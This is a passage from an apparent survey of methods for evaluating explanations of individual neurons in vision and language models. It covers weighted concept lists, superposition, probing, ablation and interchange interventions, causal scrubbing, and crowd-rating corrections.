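Oikarinen and Weng's weighted lists avoid cut-offs. Each concept in a list has its own weight, so the list can show that a neuron responds strongly to snow and weakly to dogs, whereas a logical formula treats all concepts joined by OR as equal. Finding a list is also much faster than finding a formula, taking about four seconds per neuron.

For the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average correlations between predicted and real activations on new images were:

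| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 |
| Weighted list, using the dataset's own labels | 0.29 |
| Weighted list, using labels from an image-and-text model | 0.38 |

The first three methods give each neuron a single description, so the weighted lists have the advantage of being longer. Those in the last row may also benefit because the model that supplied the labels came from the same family as the simulator. The researchers repeated the test with a simulator from a different family, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

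Even the best average, 0.38, corresponds to only 14% of the variance. In a large vision transformer, the same method reached 0.22, or about 5%. A list of up to ten named concepts therefore leaves most of the neurons' behaviour unpredicted, though the neurons may still have describable roles. Some of the unexplained variance may come from concepts missing from the list of candidates, errors in estimating whether a concept is present, or the limit of ten concepts.

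### Scoring each role separately

For language models, researchers have tried writing several sentences per neuron and scoring each one. In *NeuronScope*, a language model writes a broad explanation from the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. A second step splits this explanation into single conditions, and a third groups conditions with similar meanings. The program then rewrites each group's explanation about five times, using the explanation's simulation score as feedback.

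The method found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Rewriting the explanations raised their average scores by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model and layer. Both versions used the same groups of concepts, so the gain comes from rewriting the explanations rather than splitting them. The scores measure how well each explanation fits its own group of texts, not how much of the neuron's activity the groups cover together. The starting texts also would not include a role that appears only at weak activations.

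*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) looks further down the activation range, using 1,000 texts spread evenly over the top 1% of a neuron's activations. PRISM sorts the texts into five clusters by meaning, and a language model describes each cluster. The neuron probably has one role if the five descriptions are very similar and several if they are very different. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly having a single role, the descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an".

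To test the descriptions, the researchers adapted CoSy to text. They generated texts from each description and computed the AUC against control texts. They also repeated the test with descriptions that belonged to other neurons. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

| Descriptions | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| PRISM, with descriptions from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

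OpenAI's single explanations had an average AUC of 0.64. PRISM's 0.85 is not directly comparable because it counts only the best of five descriptions. Five unrelated descriptions reach 0.65 when scored this way, so 0.85 should be compared with 0.65 rather than 0.5. The gap of 0.20 suggests that at least one of the five descriptions usually fits. PRISM's average description was no better than OpenAI's.

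For a neuron with several roles, as in the French-and-hexadecimal example, the score should measure the share of the neuron's activity that its descriptions cover as a set. Neither the best score nor the average does this. The best score reflects only one of the five descriptions, and the average falls whenever the method splits one role into five clumsy parts.

### Splitting the neuron itself

Another option is to change the network so that each role has its own unit. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) do this in *DUNE* without changing what the network computes. They rely on the fact that a neuron's value before its nonlinear function is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. If pictures of dogs and violins both activate a neuron, they probably do so through different parts of that sum.

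For each of a neuron's strongest examples, the method lists how much every unit in the previous layer contributed. It groups the examples with similar contributions and creates a subunit for each group. It then divides the neuron's input weights among the subunits. Suppose that a neuron has three inputs with weights of 2, 3 and 1. The first contributes mainly on dogs, the second mainly on violins, and the third on both:

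| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Dog subunit | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Violin subunit | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |

The weights in each column add up to the original weight, so the two subunits always add up to the original neuron's value.

In the last layer of DINOv2, an image model, the subunits were much easier to describe than the neurons. On a measure of how similar a unit's strongest examples are, neurons scored 36.2 and subunits 64.9. On Oikarinen and Weng's simulation score, with one concept per unit, neurons scored 10.5 and subunits 34.1. The best SAE variants scored 56.9 and 33.0 on these measures. The model's accuracy stayed at 84.3% with the subunits, while most of the SAEs lowered it by between one and seven percentage points.

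DUNE also has an R² of 100%, but so would any division of the weights that adds up correctly, even a random one. Only the other scores are therefore evidence that the subunits have clear roles. This test had about eight times as many subunits as neurons, and a full account of a neuron would have to describe all of its subunits. Subunits of different neurons may also represent the same concept, because the method treats each neuron separately.

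Bağcı and colleagues also used the subunits to edit a captioning model. When they suppressed the subunits for one object, such as a cake, the captions still mentioned more of the other objects than when they edited whole neurons or SAE features.

### Superposition

DUNE divides up one neuron at a time, so it doesn't deal with concepts that several neurons represent together. The usual explanation for such concepts is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. For example, a layer with four neurons could assign a different pair of neurons to each concept. There are six possible pairs, so four neurons can represent six concepts:

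| Concept | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active neurons | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 |

If only one concept is present at a time, the active pair of neurons identifies it. But if A and F are both present, all four neurons are active, and the network can't distinguish this from any other combination of concepts that activates all four. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that are rare and seldom occur together.

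In this layer, every neuron is involved in three concepts. If the concepts are equally common, the explanation "active on A" for neuron 1 has perfect precision but a recall of one third. No better label exists unless A, B and C have something in common. The low score results from the researcher's choice of unit, since an explanation of the pair "1 and 2" could be perfect.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, deliberately produced superposition in a small language model. They started with a layer of 8,192 neurons in which only the eight strongest stay active on each token, so each neuron tends to have a narrow role. They then trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate it. About 20 new neurons accounted for 80% of the response to any one original neuron, and about 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of what activated one new neuron.

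These numbers are consistent, since the new layer is eight times smaller and 20 × 8 = 160. One new neuron combined four unrelated roles, which involved parts of the body, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. But the weights of each new neuron still resembled an average of the weights of the neurons it combined, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control.

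### Probing groups of neurons

If several neurons jointly represent a concept, a researcher can try to detect it from all of them at once with a simple classifier called a probe. The probe multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the concept as present if the total is above a threshold.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained probes that could use at most k neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, the concept may have a dedicated neuron. If accuracy keeps rising as k grows, several neurons probably represent it together. They tested more than 100 concepts in seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Trying every group of k neurons is impractical, so for most values of k they trained a probe on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, and repeated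 this with the rest.

They found that many neurons in early layers responded to large collections of unrelated phrases, and that a combination of these neurons could identify a particular phrase, such as "social security". Patterns in the weights suggested that the first quarter of the layers relied on superposition much more than the rest. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to broader properties of the text, such as whether it was Python code. Larger models needed fewer neurons per concept on average, although this varied between concepts.

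The errors of a one-neuron probe also give some information about the neuron. If a probe for French text finds most of the French but also gives many false alarms, the neuron may have several roles, or it may respond to something broader, such as any foreign language. If the text the probe flags is nearly always French but the probe misses much of the French, the neuron may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns.

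A probe's result depends on which inputs researchers choose as examples without the concept. A probe for politicians that compares their names with random words would mostly find neurons that respond to people, while one that compares them with other people's names could find neurons that respond to politics in general. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that no available method can establish that a neuron has only one role, even when it seems to.

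Probes can also test whether an explanation fits a group of neurons better than a single one. In their audit of OpenAI's explanations, Huang and colleagues picked the neurons in a layer whose explanations were most similar to the one under test. They trained a probe to predict from these neurons whether a text fitted the explanation. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on randomly chosen neurons. These are the average F1 scores for 300 explanations:

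| Number of neurons | Neurons with similar explanations | Random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Without a probe, the random baseline was 0.00, so training a probe on just one random neuron was enough to raise it to 0.29.

As the groups grew, the scores of random neurons improved much faster than those in the first column. With 16 neurons, a researcher who picked neurons at random would do almost as well as one who used the explanations, even though 16 is only 0.25% of the neurons in a GPT-2 XL layer. The first column alone is therefore weak evidence that concepts are shared among neurons and that groups of neurons match the explanations better.

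Huang and colleagues interpret the shrinking difference as a sign that the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones. Information about these concepts may instead be so widespread that almost any 16 neurons contain a good deal of it. The probe may also account for part of the result, because a classifier with more inputs has more ways to pick up patterns that happen to go along with the concept. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, but it does show that the F1 of 0.73 isn't evidence that the explanations identified the right group of neurons.

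### The dispute over the right unit

Many researchers have concluded from results like these that neurons are the wrong thing to explain. Huang and colleagues argue that individual neurons are not the best unit of analysis and that researchers should explain how groups of neurons work together. Zhou and colleagues make the common argument that superposition gives a single neuron several meanings, while an SAE can learn features that are closer to having one each. The detection scores in the section on predicting activations support this view, since SAE features scored far higher than neurons in both Gemma and Llama.

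Other scores don't consistently favour SAE features or neurons. In the FADE results, SAE features scored higher on natural texts and neurons scored higher on generated ones. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, the best of five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85 and 0.71 for neurons in two models, and 0.57 and 0.54 for SAE features in two others. Because the models were different, these scores don't directly compare neurons with SAE features.

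Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenge the idea that researchers need SAEs to find compact explanations of a model's behaviour. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that can produce a behaviour when all other units' activations are fixed at their averages. The behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does", where the nearby plural "managers" could mislead the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly. Circuits made of SAE features had to be about as large to do the same.

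Earlier studies had found that neurons gave much larger circuits. Arora and colleagues trace the difference to two choices:

- Earlier comparisons used the entries of the vector that a layer outputs, after the output weights have mixed all the neurons together. Those entries are not neurons in the sense of a unit with its own activation. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.
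- The usual method for ranking units by importance is noisy in deep networks. A newer method, which needs only one pass backwards through the network instead of ten, closed the remaining gap.

They also point out some drawbacks of SAEs. An SAE reproduces a layer's activations only approximately, so every circuit includes an unexplained error term. A single feature can also have several meanings, and researchers have to train a new SAE to study a model at another stage of its training.

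A small circuit may still be hard to understand, though, because two hundred neurons could be enough for one task and have many other roles on other texts. Arora and colleagues tested whether the neurons also had recognizable roles by asking a version of the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. Using the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, they selected 23 of them by hand and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' supposed roles.

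One neuron in the "say a capital" group had an especially clear role. Changing its activation was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. But this account does not cover the other 234 neurons in the circuit, and some of the descriptions fit only loosely. For instance, the description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". The researchers acknowledge that circuits like this still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that better ways of grouping and describing them are needed.

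The other reply to the case against neurons is to train networks in which they are easier to explain. This was the main purpose of Korznikov and colleagues' model, which has five layers and learned from simple children's stories. They ran a detection test on 100 of its neurons, with 20 new texts per neuron and GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer. They did the same for ordinary ("dense") models, which have no limit on how many neurons can be active:

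| Model | Neurons per layer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 |
| Dense, with about the same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, with the same number of neurons | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active neurons per layer | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Extra neurons alone don't explain the result, because the second dense model, which had 8,192 neurons but no limit on activity, scored only slightly higher. With the limit, the sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer as a dense one with the same loss. Across the 35 trained models, layers had to be about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant when the number of active neurons was reduced from 64 to 8.

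The sparse model can also be used to test SAEs, because its layers add up a few components from a large set, as SAEs assume. The researchers trained an SAE on one layer, with the correct number of features and of active features, and looked for the feature that best matched each neuron's output weights. The average cosine similarity was only 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a layer's output fairly well from components that differ from the ones the network uses.

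Researchers don't yet know how far these results extend to large models. The neurons in the sparse model respond to concepts such as loud noises, making plans, and the moral at the end of a story. Korznikov and colleagues note that a model this small can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world, and such concepts may be harder to fit into single neurons.

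## Testing the effect of a neuron on the model's output

Knowing what activates a neuron or other unit doesn't show whether the model uses it. A neuron encodes information if someone could work out that information from its activation, but the model uses the information only if it affects the output.

Input-side scores don't measure whether a neuron affects the model's output. Suppose a network has a neuron that is active exactly on years, and a copy of the network is identical except that this neuron's output weights are zero. In the copy, the neuron adds nothing to the vector that later layers receive, so it can't affect the output. Its activation on any text is the same as in the original, because activation depends only on the neuron's input weights and on earlier layers. R², correlation, precision, recall and simulation scores all compare an explanation with these activations, so the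 explanation gets the same score for both neurons.

Real networks also contain information that they may not use. In the audit of OpenAI's explanations, classifiers could detect many concepts fairly well from 16 randomly chosen neurons, but the model is unlikely to rely on whichever 16 neurons a researcher happens to pick. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to intervene by changing a neuron's activation while the model runs and observing what happens to the output.

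### Ablation

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation a with some other value a′. This changes the vector that later layers receive by (a′ − a) · v, where v is the neuron's list of output weights. There are three common choices for a′:

- Zero ablation sets it to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average activation over a dataset.
- Resampling ablation sets it to the neuron's activation on another input, chosen at random.

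The choice of replacement value can matter a lot. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 4.9 and 5.1, so it carries almost no information about the input. Zero ablation removes about 5 · v at every token and may badly disrupt the model, while mean ablation changes almost nothing. If another neuron's activation is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 5, a value that later layers never normally receive, while resampling always gives 0 or 10.

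Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling. Researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model would work equally well without it. Resampling tests this claim directly because it keeps the usual range of activations and breaks only their connection to the input.

Ablation alone measures how important a neuron is, not whether its explanation is right. If removing a "years" neuron makes the model much worse at predicting text, the reason may have nothing to do with years. To test the explanation, researchers need to use it to predict something about the output.

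### Ablation scoring

OpenAI's more expensive test of its neuron explanations, ablation scoring, does this. Researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the ones that the simulator predicts from the explanation, and then compare the model's output with its original output. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the comparison uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities P and Q are:

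JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ. The divergence is 0 if the two sets are identical.

The divergence also depends on how much the neuron matters, so it needs a baseline. Mean ablation is a natural one, because it shows what happens to the output when nobody knows anything about the neuron except its average. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens (the numbers are invented):

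| Activation used | Probability of token 1 | Probability of token 2 | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Simulated from the explanation | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.0067 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0507 |

The simulated activations leave 13% of the divergence that mean ablation causes, so the explanation would score 1 − 0.13 = 0.87.

Unlike correlation, this score penalizes each wrong prediction according to how much it changes the output, so a mistake on a token where the neuron makes no difference does not lower the score. The score is undefined for a neuron that has no effect on the output, because both divergences are zero, and it is mostly noise for a neuron with a tiny effect. Ablation scoring also tests only explanations of what activates the neuron, not explanations of how the neuron affects the output.

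### Interchange interventions

Interchange interventions test the stronger claim that the output depends on the neuron because of the concept in its explanation. Researchers run the model on a base input and a source input, then run the base input again with the neuron set to its activation on the source input. If the claim is right, the output should change to the one that fits the source input.

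*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* illustrates this with the prompt "The year after Y is". When Y is 2023, the model should predict 2024. Suppose that a neuron's explanation is "years", and researchers replace its activation with the one from "The year after 2000 is". The model should now predict 2001. If it still predicts 2024, the neuron does not control the year in this task. In symbols, the claim is that for every base b and source s,

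τ(M_{a ← a(s)}(b)) = τ(M(s))

Here M is the model, a(s) is the neuron's activation on the source, and τ picks out the part of the output that matters for the task.

The prompt about years only illustrates the method. For their experiments, Huang and colleagues chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which covered about 80,000 (27%) of the GPT-2 XL explanations. They designed two tasks for each concept and checked that the model could do them. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, naming a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense, and choosing "she" to refer to Alice. Each task had 256 pairs of base and source inputs, and the score was the share of pairs for which the swap produced the expected output.

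The researchers swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons in a layer at once, starting with the most relevant ones. They compared three ways of ranking the neurons:

- by how confidently OpenAI's explanations linked them to the concept
- by how closely their activations matched the presence of the concept in the test inputs
- at random

Ranking neurons by activations worked far better than ranking them by explanations or at random. For most tasks, ranking by explanations was about as good as random. For numbers, it was better than random but still far worse than ranking by activations. Using the explanations to choose which neurons to edit would therefore usually work about as well as choosing at random.

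Even with the best ranking, it took the top 20% of neurons in the first layer, or 1,280 neurons in GPT-2 XL, to account for 80% of the effect. In the middle and later layers, swaps had an effect only when they covered several consecutive layers. The researchers found no single neuron that could change the model's behaviour in the expected way on any task.

This test is demanding because the base and the source always contained examples of the same concept, such as two different numbers. If a neuron has the same activation on every number, "numbers" describes it perfectly, but swapping its activation between two numbers changes nothing. Failing the test is therefore evidence that a neuron doesn't convey which number is present, not that it ignores numbers. However, the ranking based on activations was tested in the same way and did much better, so the test's difficulty doesn't fully explain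 why the explanations did so badly.

Changing a single neuron can still have a clear effect on the model's predictions, as it did for the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large and the "say a capital" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Describing what a neuron does to the output

OpenAI's explanations came from texts that activate the neurons, so it isn't surprising that they are poor guides to the neurons' effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to describe the effects directly:

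- Vocabulary projection compares the neuron's output weights with the model's internal vector for each token. A language model then summarizes the tokens that the neuron promotes or suppresses most, up to 50 of each.
- Token change fixes the neuron's activation at a high value while the model reads 32 random passages, and records which tokens' scores change most on average.

Vocabulary projection takes only one matrix multiplication, but it leaves out what later layers do with the neuron's contribution. Token change includes these indirect effects.

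To test a description, the researchers amplified the unit while the model continued openings such as "I think", producing 12 short texts. They did the same with two other units chosen at random. A language model then judged which of the three sets of texts best matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. In a separate input test, the researchers checked whether the unit was more active on sentences written to fit the description than on neutral ones.

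The researchers applied both tests to SAE features in three models and to 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, while those based on outputs did better on the output test. The gap varied between models and types of unit, and the largest gaps were 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three sources of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. The exception was the input test for Llama's neurons, where Choi and colleagues' descriptions scored highest, probably because the selection process had favoured descriptions that predicted activations well.

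Output-based descriptions can also help with units that appear inactive. The researchers sampled 1,850 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that never activated on the texts in a public database, and so had no activating texts to describe. Prompts based on the output descriptions activated 62% of the features trained on the vector that runs between layers, and 9% of those trained on the outputs of neuron layers.

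These methods can only describe effects in terms of the model's vocabulary, so they are less suitable for neurons that track something like position. The output test also gives noisy results for individual units, so it is more useful for comparing methods.

Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring measures whether a description becomes easier to guess from the model's output:

S = average of [ln p(z | text with the intervention) − ln p(z | text without it)]

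Here z is the description, and p is the probability a language model assigns to it given the text. If p rises from 1% to 8% between two texts, the pair contributes ln(0.08/0.01), or about 2.1.

A strong enough intervention can make the model produce much the same output whatever the prompt. This effect is easy to describe but not very informative, so Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions of the same strength. They measure strength by how much the model's probabilities change on average.

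Researchers tested intervention scoring on SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Real descriptions scored higher than random ones, and features from a trained SAE scored higher than those from an untrained one. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing scores of input-based explanations. Some features, such as one that promotes words about reputation, seem uninterpretable from the texts that activate them but have effects that are easy to describe, so discarding every feature with a low input-based score would lose these features.

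### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Output-based descriptions are based on the words a neuron promotes or suppresses, but some neurons barely promote or suppress any particular words. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT2-medium. Neuron 945 has some of the largest weights in the model, which is unusual because training penalizes large weights. But its direct effect on the scores of different tokens varies less than that of any other neuron. Because it is in the last layer, it also has no later neurons to influence.

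The explanation involves a step called layer normalization. Before the model turns its final vector x into token scores, it rescales the vector:

LayerNorm(x) = (x − average of x's entries) / (standard deviation of x's entries)

Neuron 945 adds a large amount to x in a direction that matters very little to the token scores. This increases the standard deviation, so the normalization shrinks everything else in the vector, including the parts that do determine the scores. If the standard deviation doubles, the scores are cut in half:

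| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score when the neuron is inactive | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Score when the neuron is active | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the model becomes less confident. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so Gurnee and colleagues call this an entropy neuron.

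The researchers tested the idea by fixing the neuron's activation at various values and comparing the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values greatly increased the standard deviation and the entropy but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. The model's loss rose or fell depending on whether its predictions had been not confident enough or too confident. A neuron in the previous layer has output weights pointing in nearly the opposite direction, and it makes the model more confident.

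Vocabulary projection would produce an almost meaningless list of tokens for neuron 945. An intervention test that only checked whether the model's top answer changed would usually show no effect. Researchers could detect this neuron's role only because they measured a property of the output other than the top answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also caution that fixing an activation shows what a neuron can do, but not how the model normally uses it. They noticed that raising the neuron's activation sometimes reduced the entropy, so the full mechanism may be more complicated.

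Other neurons act on a particular component of the model, such as an attention head, which moves information from one token to another. When a head is not needed, it often directs nearly all its attention to the special token at the start of the text, so the head's output is very small. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that helps switch off a head in layer 5 in this way. They removed the neuron's contribution from the input to that head only. When the neuron's activation was positive, removing it made the head attend less to the start token and increased the head's output.

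### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers who study circuits have more systematic criteria for this kind of test. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It identified a circuit of attention heads that leads the model to predict "Mary" instead of "John".

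They measured performance, F, as the average difference between the scores of the correct name and the repeated name. For the whole model, M, this was 3.56. To test the circuit, C, they replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages. They then applied three criteria, in which K is a set of components to remove and "\" means "without":

- Faithfulness: the circuit should perform about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, which means that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.
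- Completeness: the two should remain similar after researchers remove any part of the circuit from both, so |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every K.
- Minimality: every component v should be needed in some situation, so there should be some K for which removing v as well makes a large difference to F(C \ K).

An account of how a model does a task can be faithful without being complete. Suppose the model contains two identical circuits, and either one is enough to do the task. An account that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove that circuit from both the account and the model, the account has nothing left, while the model can still do the task.

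Testing every possible set K of heads isn't practical. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, from both the circuit and the full model, the two still performed similarly. When they searched for the most damaging sets, the difference in performance reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original performance. The circuit was therefore incomplete, and it was hard to interpret the damaging sets, which usually mixed different types of heads. In the minimality test, every component could change performance by at least 1% of the original, but some contributed very little.

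The same criteria can apply to an explanation of a single neuron if the activations that it predicts take the place of the circuit:

- The explanation is faithful if the output stays about the same when researchers use the predicted activations instead of the real ones, which is what ablation scoring measures.
- It is complete if this remains true when they also remove other neurons, since the neuron may have a role that matters only when its backups are missing.
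- It is minimal if every part of it is needed. For the explanation "French words or hexadecimal codes", researchers could stop predicting activity on the codes and check whether the output moves further from the original.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests an explanation by swapping activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should not hurt the model's performance. Suppose the hypothesis is that one part of a model checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. The answer is yes for both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so swapping that part's activation between the two lists should not affect performance. If another part is irrelevant under the hypothesis, researchers can replace its activation with one from any input. They make as many of these swaps as possible at once, throughout the network, and measure how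 much worse the model performs.

An explanation of a single neuron divides inputs into groups. If the comma neuron's explanation is "previous token contains a comma", researchers can swap the neuron's activations between any two tokens that follow a comma, and between any two that don't. These swaps test whether the variation within each group affects the output, which R² doesn't measure.

Swapping each activation for that of a random member of its group is a stricter test than replacing it with the group's average. If the variance within a group is σ², the average squared change is 2σ² with swapping and σ² with the average.

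Causal scrubbing tests only whether an explanation groups inputs correctly. "Previous token contains a comma" and "previous token contains no comma" produce the same two groups, so they pass or fail together. An explanation that put every input in its own group would pass automatically because it would allow no swaps. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

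### When interventions mislead

An intervention can fail to detect a neuron's role because other components take over. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues removed all the heads they had identified as copying the correct name to the output. Performance fell by only 5%, because other heads started doing the same job. They suspect that training with dropout causes this by rewarding models that can cope with missing components. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons, which can also act as backups, and warn that redundant paths through the network complicate ablation studies.

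Removing a neuron may have no effect even if the model normally uses it, because other components can compensate. Researchers can address this by also removing the components likely to compensate. They can also change only the neuron's direct contribution to the output and hold the other components fixed, so that none of them can compensate. Wang and colleagues originally found the name-copying heads with this second method, which showed that the heads had large effects.

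Interventions can also create effects that don't normally occur, especially if they push an activation far outside its usual range. Researchers can reduce this risk by setting the neuron to an activation it has on another input, or by comparing the results with those of equally strong interventions on random units. Neither method removes the risk entirely, because an activation that is normal for one neuron may never occur together with the current activations of the others.

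Finally, results can depend on the inputs and the type of ablation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied the connections between components in three small language models. When they measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small exactly, one input at a time, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. With a popular method that estimates the effects using less computation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

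This variation makes it risky to draw conclusions from one example, but it affects averages less. If the standard deviation is half of the average effect, then the average over 100 inputs has a standard error of 5% of that effect. Small errors matter more when researchers use the estimated effects to decide which connections belong in a circuit. When Méloux and colleagues repeated this process on random resamples of their data, the connections in two circuits had an average overlap (intersection over union) of 0.56.

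Changing the method could have an even larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the researchers looked for the circuit that predicts a later year than the one in the prompt. One set of choices gave a circuit with 28 connections, and another gave one with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. They disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, so the researchers could not have used a faithfulness score to tell which circuit was right.

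Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on at least 100 resamples and reporting how much the results vary. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. They also recommend varying the intervention to see whether the findings hold. Their measurements concern connections and circuits, but the same precautions make sense for single neurons.

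### Training models to predict interventions

Running a separate intervention for every question takes a lot of compute, so researchers have started training language models to predict the results. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first appeared November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues gave a model factual prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". They replaced some of the model's internal activations with those from a similar prompt about Rome and recorded whether the answer changed, and to what. They then trained an "explainer" model to predict both.

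When Qwen3-8B was the model under study, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the full result correctly in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 5.0% for Qwen3-8B without this training. Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the two trained models as evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. They found a similar pattern when the models predicted how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would affect the answer.

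These interventions replaced activations across a quarter of the model's layers at a time, so the results don't show that a model could predict the effect of changing one neuron. Even for these larger changes, the best explainer was wrong in more than a third of cases. Li and colleagues recommend checking such predictions against real interventions whenever the stakes are high.

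## Comparison with human judgement and with known functions

Most of the scores described so far rely on a dataset's labels or on another model to decide whether an explanation fits an input. Both are sometimes wrong, so researchers need an independent standard. They can ask people to judge explanations, try their methods on functions whose correct description they already know, or study a few neurons so closely that they can rebuild them by hand.

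### What crowd studies measure

The usual crowd study measures only recall, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, because paid raters see only the inputs on which a neuron is most active. *Beyond Top Activations* instead uses human ratings to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of a concept across all the images in a dataset. Doing this directly would cost about $600 for one explanation of one neuron, since there are 50,000 images and each needs three ratings at $0.004. The researchers therefore estimate the correlation from a small sample. They use the fact that correlation is an average over images:

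r = average of āᵢ · c̄ᵢ

Here āᵢ is the activation on image i and c̄ᵢ is the concept label (1 or 0), each after subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

A purely random sample would work badly for rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images show the concept, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of missing all of them. The researchers therefore favour images on which the product āᵢ · c̄ᵢ is probably large. They don't know c̄ᵢ before the raters answer, so they estimate it roughly with SigLIP, a model that compares images with text. They draw 80% of the sample this way and 20% at random, so that images with inaccurate SigLIP estimates can still be selected.

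The calculation then corrects for the uneven sampling, so an image with 20 times its normal chance of selection counts a twentieth as much. This technique, importance sampling, cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

### Correcting for raters' mistakes

The raters were also wrong about 23% of the time on images with known labels. In an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), the error rate was 13% on five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", so this figure can vary a lot.

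An error rate of 23% is a serious problem for rare concepts. A rater who judged all 50,000 images would pick about 38 of the 50 that show the concept, but also about 11,500 that don't. If three raters made independent mistakes, a majority vote would still pick about 6,700 wrong images.

The researchers therefore use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the concept is present:

P = π · L₁ / (π · L₁ + (1 − π) · L₀)

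In this formula, π is the probability before anyone has rated the image. L₁ is the probability of getting these particular ratings if the concept is present, and L₀ is the same probability if it is absent. For two "yes" ratings and one "no", L₁ is 0.77² × 0.23 and L₀ is 0.23² × 0.77. With three raters, the estimates are:

| "Yes" ratings | Majority vote | Bayes, starting from 5% | Bayes, starting from 50% |
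|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
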